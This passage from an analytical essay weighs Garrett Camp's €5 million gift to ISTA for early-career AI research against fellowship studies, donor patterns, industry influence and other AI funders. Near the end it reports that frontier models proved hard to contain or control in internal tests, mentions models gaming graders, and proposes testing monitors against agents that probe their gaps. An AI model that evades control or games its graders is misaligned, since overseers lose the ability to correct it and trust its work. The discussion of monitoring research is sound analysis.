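If ISTA spent the whole gift on two-year postdocs, it could pay for about 28. With the gain that Jacob and Lefgren found, they would together write 28 extra papers over five years, at about €180,000 per paper. If the Dutch and British results applied instead, they would write no extra papers. If the career effect from the later NIH study held, one or two more of them would become independent researchers.

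These sums may understate what the gift does for science. The studies measure how much a grant helps the person who wins it, but a donor usually cares about the total amount of research. Suppose Anna publishes six papers on a fellowship and would have published five in another job, so she gains one paper. If somebody who would otherwise have left research takes that other job and writes five papers there, science gains six. A gift that creates a new position can therefore achieve more than a comparison of winners and losers suggests.

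However, Camp's gift may not have created new positions, because the host groups have other grants and might have employed the four winners anyway. This is the main reason to expect less from the first cohort than from a fellowship that brings in someone new. A later call that funded people from outside would be easier to justify.

Most of the evidence also comes from medicine, where an experiment may need years of laboratory work and expensive materials. A theorem about private running totals needs mostly a mathematician's time, so a salary alone may achieve more. But AI tools now do part of that mathematics, as they did for the lower bound by Harrison and Leeman, so results from the 1980s and 1990s are a poor guide to what an extra year of a postdoc's time would produce in 2026.

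The program is too small for ISTA to repeat these studies by following its own winners and runners-up. Even if publication counts varied only by chance, ISTA would need about 86 winners and 86 runners-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from five papers to six. ISTA would learn more by asking every applicant a few years later whether they carried out their proposed project. If most of the rejected projects went ahead with other funding, the program was adding little.

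### Longer and freer funding

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, found a much larger effect from a different kind of support. They compared 73 biomedical researchers appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its researchers change direction, and in the period studied it funded them for five years at a time. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more definite goals. HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI researchers also published more papers that did worse in citations than any of their earlier work, as one would expect of people who take more risks.

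The blog Nintil suspects that this effect is too large to be true and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay himself has said it isn't clear how well the model would scale. The most obvious problem is selection, because HHMI tries to find scientists who are about to do outstanding work, and a comparison based on their past record can't fully correct for HHMI's skill at spotting them.

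If even half of the effect is real, it is an argument for longer awards. The €5 million would pay for 11 postdocs for five years instead of 28 for two. But a longer contract wouldn't necessarily let postdocs choose their own research, because they work in a professor's group and normally on something the professor cares about. ISTA itself is more like HHMI, because it selects very few professors and gives them core funding they can use as they like. So the study supports the way taxpayers already fund ISTA more than it supports Camp's program.

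### Where science donors give

Private donors can give to whoever they like, unlike public research agencies, which follow published rules. Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2024), in *Mapping philanthropic support of science*, used US tax forms from 2010 to 2019 to trace private donations. They identified 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, among organisations that fund or carry out research and higher education. The total overstates support for science, because donors earmark only 30% to 40% of their gifts to universities for research.

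Donors tended to give close to home. About 35% of grants stayed in the donor's state, compared with the 5% expected if location hadn't mattered. Donors also tended to keep funding the same recipients. 69% of grants were followed by another the next year, and after seven years of support the chance of an eighth was nearly 90%. The typical amount hardly changed over time. Institutions that received a lot from donors also tended to receive a lot from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, so private money mostly reinforced existing advantages.

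Camp's gift follows only part of this pattern. It went to an institute that already had generous public funding and a high success rate with European grants. Niklas Schmidt's remarks suggest that a personal introduction helped, and Shekhtman and colleagues think social and professional ties may explain much of the local giving they found. But Klosterneuburg is far from anywhere Camp is known to have lived or worked. The map leaves out grants to institutions abroad, so it can't show how unusual such a distant gift is.

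The 69% figure describes foundations that mostly make grants every year, so it doesn't estimate Camp's chance of giving again. Shekhtman and colleagues also found many large one-off gifts. The Camp Foundation has supported some recipients in two different years and others only once. ISTA would be unwise to hire people on the assumption that a second gift will follow.

### Technology money among AI researchers

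A map of grants shows who receives the money but not whether it changes their research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue that technology companies influence universities in some of the ways tobacco companies once did. The tobacco industry's research council funded a lot of sound science, but its lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive, looked for studies that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds, and moved money from research on the effects of smoking to the basic biology of cancer. The industry had influenced which questions researchers asked, so they didn't have to falsify anything.

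Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to count awards and grants from 14 technology companies, including Uber. Many professors didn't publish enough information to classify, so the last column of the table gives the lowest and highest shares that the data allow.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
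|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The share was the same for professors who had written about ethics as for AI professors in general. There is therefore no sign in the data that companies singled out ethics researchers, but many people who study the industry's effects have taken its money. If past jobs, internships and doctoral funding count as well, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some financial tie to the companies. The study covered four elite North American departments, which may not represent the field, and it didn't test whether the funded professors wrote anything different from the others. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence research.

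### Could Camp influence the research?

Camp is a private donor, and he gave up his vote on Uber's board in 2020. But Uber made him a billionaire, and it uses algorithms to set fares and match drivers with passengers, so research on whether those algorithms treat drivers fairly could be awkward for him. None of the four projects concerns ride-hailing, but this proves little, because ISTA has no social scientists who would be likely to propose such a study. Filip Cano's shields could even be used against Uber's interests, since a program that divides ads fairly between two advertisers could similarly divide rides between two groups of drivers.

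A subtler form of influence is more plausible. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that researchers often reduce fairness to a mathematical problem, which suits companies that want technical solutions. They make a similar distinction between privacy as keeping data from adversaries and privacy as a human right. Cano's and Joel Daniel Andersson's projects are on the technical side of both distinctions. Cano's method can keep two acceptance rates close together, but it can't determine whether a bank should use the system at all. However, ISTA's researchers had chosen this approach before Camp's gift, and mathematics is the institute's strength. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves regard company money as more acceptable for technical problems than for research on technology's effects on society.

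The usual safeguards against donor influence are to have experts choose the projects and to disclose who paid. Both exist here to some extent. ISTA has named Camp in every announcement, and its selection committee includes outsiders. If Camp has no say in the committee's decisions, he can't easily favour one project over another. The gift also gives him little leverage over the institute, since it equals about 3% of ISTA's income in 2025. By contrast, the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Abdalla and Abdalla use as an example, gets about a third of its money from industry.

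ISTA hasn't published the committee's members, the donation agreement, or any criteria beyond a few general aims, so outsiders don't know whether Camp can propose members, veto a subject or withhold later payments. The committee also sees only the proposals that people submit. A young researcher who wanted to study Uber's algorithms might not apply to a program funded by Uber's co-founder, and even an independent committee couldn't correct that. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only shows that a conflict exists, and they would keep company money out of research on AI's social effects altogether.

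ISTA could settle most of these doubts with little effort by naming the committee, publishing the clause that sets out the donor's rights, and listing the subjects of all applications without naming the applicants. Readers could see from the list if the committee kept rejecting good proposals on awkward subjects. There is no evidence so far that Camp has influenced the research, and the four projects continue work that their authors or host groups had already begun.

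### The gift beside other money for AI research

Several funders of AI research are much larger. The amounts below cover different periods and purposes, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| Source of the money | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Google.org, Google's charitable arm | $5 million | Georgia Institute of Technology |
| Garrett Camp | €5 million | Early-career researchers at ISTA |
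| The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute | £15 million at its launch in 2025 | Research groups that study how to keep advanced AI under control |
| An EU program for new centres of excellence | €27.2 million | A laboratory for trustworthy and sustainable AI in Portugal |
| LawZero's first donors | $30 million | A non-profit started by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to design safer AI |
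| Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy | $40 million offered in a 2025 call | Technical research on AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged in 2025, with no fixed end date | Health research and protection against AI's risks |

The Portuguese laboratory is the closest match in purpose. INESC reports that the research institute INESC-ID will set it up with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. INESC describes the laboratory's aims in almost the same words as ISTA uses: trustworthy, sustainable, responsible and human-centred. The laboratory has more than five times as much money as Camp gave, but ISTA doesn't have to build a new centre, so a larger share of Camp's money can go directly to researchers.

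Google.org and the OpenAI Foundation also differ from Camp in that they depend on companies that sell AI, so the objections of Abdalla and Abdalla apply more strongly to them. Camp's €5 million would pay for dozens of years of work on mathematical proofs or small experiments, but it would not be enough to train a model that could compete with the best ones.

### Everyday failures or frontier risks

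One argument for ISTA's choice is that banks, hospitals and employers already rely on models that can leak personal data, treat groups unequally or be confidently wrong. A company has little reason to pay for a theorem that its competitors can use too, so public institutes are a natural place for such work. The work also takes patience. Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed differential privacy in 2006, and Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with it, 19 years later. Researchers can do this work with open models or no model at all, so they don't need a company's permission.

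The opposing case is that the gravest risks come from frontier models, the most capable systems, which a few companies build and outsiders mostly can't examine. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. If those employees are right, a slightly better method for correcting loan decisions is a low priority. A donor worried about such models would do better to support LawZero, the Alignment Project or people who press for outside access.

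Axios reported that the employees disagreed, with some thinking the problem could be fixed and others wanting training to stop. Their fears don't measure the risk, but people inside the companies know things that almost nobody at a university does. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already warned in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold a great deal of information about their systems' risks that they don't have to share with the public. In 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems that they treat as trade secrets, and that academics who want access therefore have to accept a conflict of interest. They favoured laws that would force companies to give independent academics access, which Camp's money can't buy for ISTA.

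Some of the methods might carry over between the two cases. A shield that stops an AI agent from making forbidden payments is a simple form of control. Valentino Maiorca's research on attention heads could help people notice what a model is doing internally. Marco Pegoraro studies how a search for high confidence scores finds wrong answers that score well, and a language model has a similar fault when it learns to produce answers that its graders rate highly instead of doing its task. These are only resemblances, because ISTA's researchers have tested their methods on small classifiers, open models with a few billion parameters and AlphaFold 3, none of which tries to get around a safeguard.

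To test whether work on small models helps prepare for large ones, researchers could run the same method on a series of increasingly capable models. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of forbidden actions by a small model, 88% by a medium one and 85% by the strongest. Studying small models would then be a reasonable way to prepare for large ones, and long-term public research would deserve more money. If the figures were 90%, 75% and 20%, the method would fail on the most dangerous models. The test should also let the strongest models learn how the monitor works, since a capable agent might look for its gaps. Only the companies can run the test on their unreleased models, unless they give outsiders access.

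Evidence of what companies do without public money would also help. If Google's researchers regularly published the same privacy results within months of Andersson, his project would add little, however useful the results were. If companies adopted ISTA's methods and had nothing comparable of their own, the case for the gift would be much stronger.

Records of past harm would be less decisive. They could show how often ordinary systems leak data or discriminate, and so how much ISTA's subjects matter now. But they would be very weak evidence about a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. Someone who thinks a frontier model could cause a catastrophe within a few years could accept every figure in them and still want the money spent elsewhere.
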